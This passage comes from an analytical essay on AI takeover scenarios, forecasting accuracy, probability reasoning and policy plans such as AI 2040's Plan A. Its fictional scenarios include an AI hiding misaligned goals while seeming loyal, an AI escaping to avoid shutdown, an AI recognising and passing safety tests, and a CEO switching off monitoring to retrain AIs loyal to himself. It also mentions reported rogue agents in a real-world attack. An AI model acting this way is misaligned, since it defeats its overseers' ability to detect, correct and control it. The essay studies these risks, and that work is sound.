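They also underestimated one of the risks. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during the year, and it did. Epoch AI mentions another study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, made the same kind of mistake.

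Some people inside the AI companies have expected AGI too soon. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei had been wrong to expect it by now. He added that far more people had spent years dismissing AGI as science fiction, though this was only his impression.

*AI 2027* predicted slightly faster progress overall than occurred, in a period when even enthusiasts greatly underestimated AI revenue. That record is a good reason to take the team's next near-term forecast seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe the rest of the scenario.

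### What nobody has been able to test

The 2021 story's good record covers only the years before an AI takeover, because the story ends before one happens. In a note added later, Kokotajlo explained that he had begun a chapter on 2027 in which AI takes over, but found it difficult and confusing to write and published the earlier years without it. He wanted readers to know this because many of them had found the story reasonable without noticing that it was heading toward a takeover.

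Accurate forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores don't favour one view of takeover over another, because people who disagree completely about takeover often make similar forecasts of both. A company with $100 billion in revenue could have built a loyal AI or a disloyal one. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later.

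Kokotajlo makes a similar point about difficulty. For the 2021 story, he had to foresee the steps from predicting text to working as an agent. He told Collier that *AI 2027* required foreseeing more steps, including new kinds of AI and an intelligence explosion. When she asked how far his record should move her towards believing him in general, he replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

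Other ambitious forecasts are in the same state. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting an intelligence explosion before the end of the decade. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard marks the benchmark predictions as met, revenue as behind the forecast in early 2026, and one prediction about open-source AI as clearly wrong. It lists the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as pending.

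Some of the later steps in *AI 2027* will soon be easier to check. *AI 2027* dates the theft of Agent-2 to February 2027 and the arrival of models that reason in a form people can't read to March. Agent-4's deception, dated to that September, will be much harder to check because the AI is supposed to look loyal while it works against its makers. If every model looks loyal after that date, the prediction could have either failed or come true.

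## How probable is a story with so many steps?

The takeover in *AI 2027* depends on a long list of earlier events. By the conjunction rule, the whole list can't be more probable than its least probable event. The rule holds because every future in which China steals Agent-2 and the committee later votes to keep Agent-4 running is also a future in which China steals Agent-2.

### Ten steps at 80%

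Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. Of 1,000 possible futures, 800 would include the first step, 640 the first two and only 107 all ten. The whole story therefore has about an 11% chance, although each step is likely. This result depends heavily on the figure for each step. If each step had a 90% chance, the whole story would have a 35% chance, and if each had a 70% chance, it would have less than a 3% chance.

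But the steps of a takeover story aren't independent. If alignment turns out to be very hard, an AI is more likely both to get the wrong goals and to pass them on to its successor. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is very hard, in which case each step has a 95% chance of happening, and a one-third chance that it is easier, in which case each step has a 50% chance. Any single step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises to about 40%. Someone who had seen the first nine steps happen could be almost sure that alignment was very hard, and should give the tenth about a 95% chance.

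A takeover could also happen in other ways. If three independent routes each had an 11% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 29%. The routes probably aren't independent either, since a reliable alignment method might block all three. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 11%.

The chance that *AI 2027* comes true in detail is therefore much lower than the chance of an AI takeover. The exact story, with its 6–4 vote and its robot factories, almost certainly won't happen, but many details could change without affecting the ending. For example, OpenBrain might have raced just as hard if China had never stolen anything. To estimate the chance of any takeover, it makes more sense to multiply the probabilities of only the steps that nearly every route needs: AI becomes powerful enough, it has goals its makers didn't intend,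 nobody stops it in time, and people can't take back control.

### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, but it often makes it seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 245 students in Canada in April 1982 (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Half of them estimated the chance of a flood in North America the following year that drowned more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

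The two psychologists ran a similar test that July on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations. The more detailed story got more than three times the probability. Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it easier to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together.

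The analysts who read about Poland may have had a good reason for their higher estimates, if they learned of a route to a crisis that the others had overlooked. A scenario can raise a reader's estimate for the same reason. But this doesn't explain another of the experiments, in which 115 students saw both statements side by side. They had to say whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, yet 58% chose it. When the age belonged to a different man, and so didn't help to explain the heart attack, only 29% of another group made the mistake.

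Collins reports in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. A reader of *AI 2027* could ask how many of 1,000 futures contain an AI takeover, and then how many of those also contain a stolen model and a divided committee. The second number can't be larger than the first.

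Yudkowsky applied these experiments to futurism in *Conjunction Fallacy*, long before he helped write the story of Sable. He asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. The story of Sable has many such details, so he and Soares have good reason to insist that it isn't a prediction.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, found that working through scenarios can mislead careful people too. In exercises described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts considered detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes tended to add up to more than 100%. An expert might give a 60% chance that Canada stays together and a 60% chance that it breaks up, because both stories now seem plausible.

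Open-minded experts were still the better forecasters. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount they should have, compared with 19% for the more dogmatic experts. Their openness helps them learn from events, but it also makes them easier to sway with stories. A reader can guard against this by giving a probability to every outcome, including the dull ones, and checking that the total is 100%.

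### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to multiply the steps is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, would happen by 2070. He gave each step a probability assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

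| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power than a dangerous one that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the dangerous systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
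| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. The first two steps look much more likely in late 2026 than they did in 2021. If both were certain and the other four figures stayed the same, the original total would rise from 5% to about 10%. But those four might change too, because Carlsmith had allowed for up to 50 years of progress on alignment, and AI that arrives in the 2020s leaves far less time.

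Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the number. His low and high figures for each step gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also said that visions of the future this specific tend to be wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them had considered.

### Multiplying too many doubts

Anyone can make an event look very unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and doubting each one a little. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who had cleared the first few hurdles was clearly much stronger than Silver had assumed, and should have had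 better than even odds at the rest.

Carlsmith discusses the same problem. People find it hard to imagine how much they would have changed their minds if the earlier steps had happened. They also avoid giving very high probabilities. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance, the chance of all ten is about 90%, but a cautious person who writes 90% for each gets about 35%. A catastrophe might also happen even if one of the steps didn't, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that.

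One way to test such a calculation is to list the steps needed for people to stay in control. Companies might have to find a reliable method of alignment, use it even when it slows them down, protect their models from theft, and so on. If there were ten such steps and each had an 80% chance, multiplying them would give people an 11% chance of staying in control. Someone who accepted both calculations would give takeover and continued human control an 11% chance each, but the two must add up to 100%. At least one list must contain steps that aren't necessary or that make each other more likely.

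According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Soares treats the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any of several conditions could cause a catastrophe alone. But multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also give a high number. When Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report, he multiplied three steps of his own and got about 77%, because he gave each a probability of 85% or 95%. Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps and still got about 5%. This is only a weak check, because he deliberately kept his figures consistent, but it shows that the number of steps explains little of the gap between their estimates. They disagree about how hard alignment is and whether people would correct their mistakes in time.

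The way someone summarises uncertainty can also produce a very low estimate. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He argues that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. Even if the true risk is probably that low, the overall chance of catastrophe can be much higher. For example, if there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%, the overall chance is 12.6%. People deciding how much to spend on prevention need this average.

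### Asking critics which step fails

Defenders of detailed scenarios say that a concrete story forces critics to be concrete too. Carlsmith similarly argues for using numbers, which he thinks lead to more productive disagreement than phrases such as "significant risk".

This is partly right. titotal could criticize a specific curve in *AI 2027*, and Steckler's objections to a military takeover are useful because he names the equipment an AI couldn't control. In November 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil used numbers to find out where they differed. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that either figure called for a serious plan. They also disagreed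 about how well future AIs would treat people.

But it is unfair to ask some critics "which step fails?" Someone who gives each of ten independent steps an 80% chance gives the whole story only an 11% chance, so they can reasonably doubt it without expecting any particular step to fail. It would be better to ask for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened, as Lifland's workshop did with its five stages.

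Refuting one step lowers the chance of a takeover by less than it lowers the chance of the route that depends on that step. If Steckler is right that an AI couldn't seize the helicopters, for example, the AI might still gain power by giving good advice. Authors can abuse this by proposing a new route every time someone refutes the old one. It would be fairer to say how much their own estimate of a takeover's probability has fallen.

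### Christiano's figures

Christiano, in whose scenario rogue agents might take over within a year, gave several probabilities in November 2026, each under different conditions. In the podcast interview with Patel, he said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed, without precautions that slowed them much. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time.

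At his Toronto lectures, according to Wells, he used a longer period and put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped governments would intervene and make the real chance lower. Spread evenly, a 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year, which fits his remark that full speed would mean significantly more than 10%.

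He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). This event is broader than a takeover, since it could include a serious attack that fell short of one. The same article begins by applying the coin flip to "the next year or so", which makes the forecast sound much more alarming than the three-year version.

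Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member was alarmed partly by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. These results are strong evidence that AI is becoming more capable but much weaker evidence about whether it will want to take over, so they should raise the first part of his estimate, on capability, more than the rest.

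### Surveys and individual guesses

Estimates from surveys are generally lower. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists argued about such risks for months. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%.

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. Other respondents were asked about the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the narrower event should have had the lower figure. The difference looks a lot like the one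 Tversky and Kahneman found in Istanbul.

In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still treated this as the most recent large survey of experts. The survey's respondents gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task, so we can learn little from their answers about how researchers see the risk after the advances of 2026.

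Individual estimates cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several in September, including 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10–25% from Amodei for a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said 10–20%, but added that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two earlier figures from Hinton, a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years and a risk of "more than 50%". According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt puts the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%.

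### Why the estimates differ so much

| Whose estimate | Event | Period and condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or a similar loss of power | No date | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Over 10% |
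| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Some form of AI takeover | By 2040 | 35–40% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years, at the fastest possible pace | About 50% |

Some of these figures don't conflict. A person can consistently give takeover a 10% probability and extinction a 1% probability. A forecast that assumes the fastest possible development should also be higher than one that allows for governments stepping in. The older estimates came before most of the evidence that alarmed Christiano.

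Even so, a large disagreement remains. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. It helps to explain this that multiplying probabilities magnifies the differences at each step. If one person gives each of four steps an 80% chance and another gives each 32%, they differ by a factor of 2.5 at every step, about as much as Kokotajlo and Erdil did, and multiplying the steps gives them totals of 41% and 1%.

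Probability estimates may also depend on whom the forecaster talks to. Carlsmith notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that he is too. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened. That works well for elections and wars, but no AI has taken over a country, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as similar.

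Experience won't quickly show how likely a takeover is. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is either 10% or 0.1%, and gives each figure a 50% chance of being right. After a year without a takeover, they should still give the 10% figure a 47% chance.

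## What have scenarios been used for?

A planner can learn something about prevention from *AI 2027* without knowing how probable its scenario is. The planner can look for points where the story could have gone differently, then ask who could have acted at each one and what they would have needed to know. A measure that would also help in other stories is more worth pursuing than one that fits only this plot.

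### Four moments in *AI 2027*

Chinese spies copy Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain's alarm goes off during the theft, too late to stop it, so the company's managers or the government would have had to act well before then. They could have done so without knowing who the spies were, as long as they knew that a foreign government would want the model and that an insider could help take it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander describes the protection needed: data centres with connections so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and guards who search people for storage devices. But good security also adds to the power of whoever runs the company, because it keeps the best model under that company's control.

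A month later, OpenBrain switches to reasoning that people can't read. Its researchers could refuse, and they know roughly what they would lose by switching, but unreadable reasoning is more efficient and a company that does without it may fall behind. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo imagines that readable reasoning takes ten times as much computing power. A year or two of growth in the supply of chips could make up for that, but only if rival companies kept their reasoning readable too, so the requirement has to apply to the whole industry.

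Real companies may face this choice sooner than OpenBrain does. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that the "golden era" of reading models' thoughts seemed to be ending. Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, is much harder to monitor than earlier models.

OpenBrain's secrecy about its internal models is a different kind of problem, because Congress and others who might object don't know the models exist. A duty to report such models has to be in place before they are built, and its wording matters because OpenBrain evades its promise to Britain's AI safety institute by counting only a public release as deployment. A rule covering any model a company uses for its own research would close this loophole. The rule would also have to specify how much outsiders can see. After the Hugging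 Face attack, Kokotajlo complained to the Senate that OpenAI had let METR study only one of several incidents.

Two members could reverse the committee's October 2027 vote by changing their minds, so it looks like the easiest moment to change. But nobody can tell them whether Agent-4 is loyal, which is what they most need to know. They could have agreed beforehand how much evidence would be enough to stop, and their governments could have prepared a treaty that reduced the downsides of stopping. Both would have had to start months before the vote.

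Even a vote to slow down might not be enough to prevent a disaster. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the slowdown ending depends on several pieces of luck. He expects that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, seen that a committee might shut it down, and escaped as a precaution. He doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment as seriously as they do in the story. He expects that if one country stopped and went back to older models, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, some developers would move abroad. He also finds the story's American election implausibly calm. Harms accepts that the ending is an exercise in hope. His list is still useful to planners, because people could work on most of these problems before the vote.

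### The same measure in other stories

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Sable | Clippy | Christiano's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make models hard to copy | Removes one reason to hurry | Could stop the theft of the weights | Could slow the escape | Protects a model that a company holds back |
| Keep reasoning readable | Could expose Agent-4 | Could expose the plan on the first night | Little use, since nobody is watching | Useful if someone reads it in time |
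| Report internal models to outsiders | Brings in critics months earlier | Useful only if Galvanic must report before the overnight run | No use, since the company doesn't know what it has | Could warn the government before the agents break out |
| Agree in advance when to stop | Could change the vote | No use, since the staff see nothing wrong | No use, since nobody suspects anything | Useful while people still control the company |

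Making models hard to copy helps at least a little in all four stories. An agreement about when to stop helps only where somebody already suspects the AI. But four stories are a small sample, and their writers know one another's work, so a measure that helps in these stories could still fail in a future none of them imagined.

Some measures help in one scenario and do harm in another. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* gives the example of models that anyone can download. They stop a few companies from holding all the power, but they also make misuse easier, so a country that allows them needs strong defences.

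Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared more stories in the *Loss of Control Playbook*. They took 12 concrete scenarios from published work and plotted them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They used economic damage as a rough guide to where each belonged, and divided the results into three degrees:

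- A *deviation* does some harm but falls short of what the US government would treat as a national-level event. The Hugging Face attack would probably count.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The playbook's precautions cover where an AI works, what it can reach from there, and what it may do without asking. People can decide these things without knowing what the AI wants or exactly what it can do, both of which researchers understand poorly. The playbook treats AI research as a high-stakes setting and recommends giving an AI only the permissions its task requires. OpenBrain could have followed this advice without establishing whether Agent-4 was loyal, because Agent-4's job was research and didn't require it to run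 the company's cybersecurity as well.

Companies will find such limits harder to keep as AI becomes more useful, because an AI with wider permissions can do more profitable work. Stix and colleagues expect that society will probably give AI systems enough access to cause a loss of control if anything triggers it. An ordinary malfunction could be the trigger, so the precautions would still matter if researchers solved alignment. The playbook doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is, and it leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain. That is a large omission for anyone worried about *AI 2027*, in which people lose control more than two years before the killing starts.

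### Testing a policy by writing it out

A policy that looks sensible at one branch point in a scenario may fail a few steps later. *Scenario scrutiny* means testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each character is acting in their own interest.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* tests a law that makes AI companies strictly liable for the harm they cause against a scenario. If Congress passed the law in 2026, it might prevent some risky public releases, but in autumn 2027 OpenBrain would still have to choose between running Agent-4 and falling behind DeepCent. The threat of a lawsuit would be weak at that point, because no court could enforce the law if Agent-4 took over. Liability might still work well against ordinary misuse, because courts would still be able to punish it.

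The same test exposes a problem with the goal of beating China to AGI. Gwern Branwen, who wrote the Clippy story, asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Someone who can't choose among these doesn't have a plan. Retraining programmes for people who lose their jobs face a simpler problem, because AI may soon be able to do the new jobs too.

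Passing the test proves little, since a determined writer can contrive a story in which almost any policy works. The authors suggest asking how contrived the story had to be. One reader added that governments often act on pride or impulse, so a story in which every country follows its interests may be too orderly to be realistic.

### The plan in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project published its own plan as a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. In the story, AI companies would have built superintelligence in 2030 without the plan.

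| Date | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI becomes a leading issue in the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and halt AI development for about six months while they set up inspections |
| 2030 | Training resumes under inspection |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise an agreed limit on AI ability at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at AI as good as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment |
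| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid work, and a public dividend supports the rest |
| 2040 | People trust the AIs enough to let them build superintelligence |

The authors designed the deal to hold even if each side tries to cheat. Only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, so the two governments can control where new ones go. Most existing chips sit in huge data centres, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. Under the deal, data centres that serve customers keep users' conversations private. Those that train new models publish everything except the weights, so outsiders can spot dangerous methods and other companies can catch up.

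The missing 1.5% of chips helps explain the date in the title. The authors calculate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, and they don't expect a treaty to last much longer than that. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it in 2023. The authors therefore want to solve alignment within about ten years, and they prefer Plan A to "Plan S", which would shut down frontier AI development. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that such deals could last for decades.

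The deal also has to leave both countries safe if it collapses. By the mid-2030s the world has far more chips than in 2029, so a new race would go much faster. Both countries therefore fit new data centres with switches that either can use to destroy the chips. China also builds its new centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its chips before the other could seize them. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

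The scenario rests on several assumptions. AI Futures Project stipulates that the American government makes good choices, but assumes that other countries follow their own interests. China agrees to the deal because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. AIs as good as top human experts remain controllable inside guarded data centres, and they solve alignment in a few years. AI Futures Project describes the deal as a recommendation but its effects as predictions, so a critic can accept that the deal would be desirable and still dispute the predicted effects.

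The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. If the risk were otherwise 50%, even a 20% chance of getting Plan A would lower the overall risk by only seven percentage points. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, probably in the first years, when they have the least experience. He thinks the next most likely is that the deal breaks down, perhaps over Taiwan. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, adds that team members disagreed about secret projects and know less about how to organise American regulation than about other parts of the plan.

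Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about the order of events. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted some of the burden. Starting at home would also save time if AI advanced faster than the negotiations. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that the writer Richard Ngo had made a related criticism, that *AI 2040* strengthens the idea of a race with China when it would be better to deny that anyone can win.

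The team tested the plan in about ten tabletop exercises, which went better on average than its usual games. This is limited support for the plan, because the players began with an informal agreement between the two countries. The games that failed may be more useful. In one, the governments restricted computing power but didn't make research public. After several years they had learned little about alignment, and a new American administration removed the limits and lost control of the AI. In another, alignment succeeded, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

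Tom Davidson objects that Plan A builds up "dry tinder", meaning chips that could power a very fast intelligence explosion if the rules collapsed. The danger depends on how much additional chips speed up AI research. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as many would make it about three times as fast. Larsen gives a larger effect, with a tenth of the chips making an intelligence explosion six times slower. If these ratios hold for a hundredfold increase, an explosion that would have taken a year could take six weeks by Kokotajlo's figure and ten days by Larsen's. Limiting chips instead of algorithms would reduce this danger, since new chips take time to build. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to this, but fewer chips would also leave less computing power for safer, less efficient methods.

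In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the proposed remedy treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are countries with their own interests. Data centres that are easy to destroy could also tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy everything after a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence works partly because some weapons would survive an attack, but these data centres wouldn't survive one. This seems a stronger objection than doubts about counting chips, because better inspections wouldn't remove the temptation to strike.

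*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that the plan's authors expect strong domestic opposition from the leading AI companies. It also criticises the plan for saying too little about how to reward safety research, on which the plan's success depends. Larsen points out that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much detail. A vaguer plan can look safer simply because its author hasn't yet had to make specific decisions, such as where to put the data centres.

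### Documented influence

80,000 Hours says that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, and Axios reports that JD Vance, the US vice president, is one of them. Other scenario writers have used it. CFG lists *AI 2027* among the projects it consulted informally, and Kokotajlo describes a later scenario, *Europe 2031*, as clearly inspired by it.

There is much less evidence that reading *AI 2027* changed what Vance did. In an interview soon after it came out, he was willing to discuss a pause in AI development but worried about what would happen if China didn't join in. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September 2026 Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The scenario may have made him take loss of control more seriously, but it didn't persuade him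 to adopt the policies its authors support.

The link is clearer in the Senate. On 30 September, the day after Vance's remarks, Kokotajlo testified before a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. He asked for AI companies to be much more open about their research and for limits on the computing power they spend on it. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent around half of their computing power on AI research, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. *AI 2040* had already proposed a limit of this kind for 2027, so at least one measure went from a scenario into Senate testimony, though it is uncertain whether any senator will act on it.

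Senators were also hearing about AI from other people. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports plans for a meeting on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. By then Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Irwin describes the bill in the same week as news of another group of rogue OpenAI agents.

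The timing of the calls to slow AI down is even weaker evidence that scenarios had an influence. On 28 July, 19 days after *AI 2040* came out, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies sent a letter asking the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development internationally. Kokotajlo called this very encouraging but didn't claim credit for it. A week before the letter, OpenAI had admitted that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, which gave employees a good reason to worry whether or not they had read a scenario.

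Kokotajlo changed his forecasts because of the attack. Lawfare reports that he raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18%, and lowered from 30% to 20% his estimate of the chance that the United States would race ahead without slowing at all.

In his testimony he noted that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had since agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but said they hadn't yet done so in any meaningful way. He proposed checking whether the companies' progress towards automating AI research was slowing, as it would be if they were really slowing down.

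## What do the scenarios leave out, and can they do harm?

In *AI 2027*, people lose control because an AI deceives them. They could also lose it without being deceived, either because they gradually stop mattering to the institutions that run their lives or because an obedient AI helps one person seize power. A reader who has learned from the fast stories to watch for a scheming AI could miss both dangers.

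### Gradual disempowerment

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term *gradual disempowerment* for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They think this could happen even if AI improves only in small steps. People influence these systems partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. AI that does the work more cheaply removes that need, and votes may then count for less too.

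Suppose a country gets 70% of its tax revenue from wages and 10% from AI companies. If the government neglects its schools, wages will eventually suffer and it will have less money to spend. Twenty years later, 10% of the revenue comes from wages and 70% from AI companies. People still vote, but neglecting the schools now costs the government little, while upsetting the AI companies could cost it most of its budget. AI also writes much of the news that voters read. Nobody planned this, and each employer replaced its workers because its competitors were doing the same.

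David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors and a former team leader at Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully did what its operators wanted. If he is right, AI companies can't remove this danger by testing their models more carefully. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the prevention has to happen outside the companies, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

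*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is weak because mass unemployment would probably bring strikes, protests and new laws, any of which could interrupt the progress. But people would have to act while their work and votes still mattered, and there may be no single event, like the committee vote in *AI 2027*, to alarm them.

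The idea has begun to reach the general public. In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* suggested in its headline that this scenario might be the hardest to stop. The scenario is still an argument about where present trends could lead, and it is harder to check than *AI 2027* because it gives no dates.

### When the AI obeys the wrong person

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* leaves a small committee with enormous power. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, tells a story in which one person gets all of it. AI Futures Project published it in October 2025, and it has the same timetable and the same fictional company. It makes four assumptions:

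- Developers can give AIs the goals they intend.
- Nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has.
- One company has a commanding lead.
- Its chief executive wants power and takes the chance to get it.

In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to push him aside. He has private access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of their conversations. In August he tells a few compliant employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the access he still lacks. With the monitoring switched off, copies of Agent-3 retrain the company's AIs. Agent-4 then appears to follow the Spec but actually aims to serve him.

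The Oversight Committee comes too late. Agent-4, which is loyal to OpenBrain's chief executive, makes Agent-5 loyal to him too, and in 2028 the President gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. The rivals' chief executives insist on testing Agent-5, but it recognises the tests and passes them. Agent-5 gives OpenBrain's chief executive better advice than it gives anyone else and promotes him on social media. He ends up ruling the country with the President as a figurehead.

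AI Futures Project reports that its team members put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming no AI takeover. A reader commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on LessWrong doubted that subtle manipulation could achieve so much, and guessed that it would improve the chief executive's odds at most tenfold, so that odds of 1 to 1,000 without a loyal AI would be only 1 to 100 with one. This is a good objection to the part about social media, but a weaker one to the part about weapons, which contain hidden flaws that Agent-5 could use in a coup.

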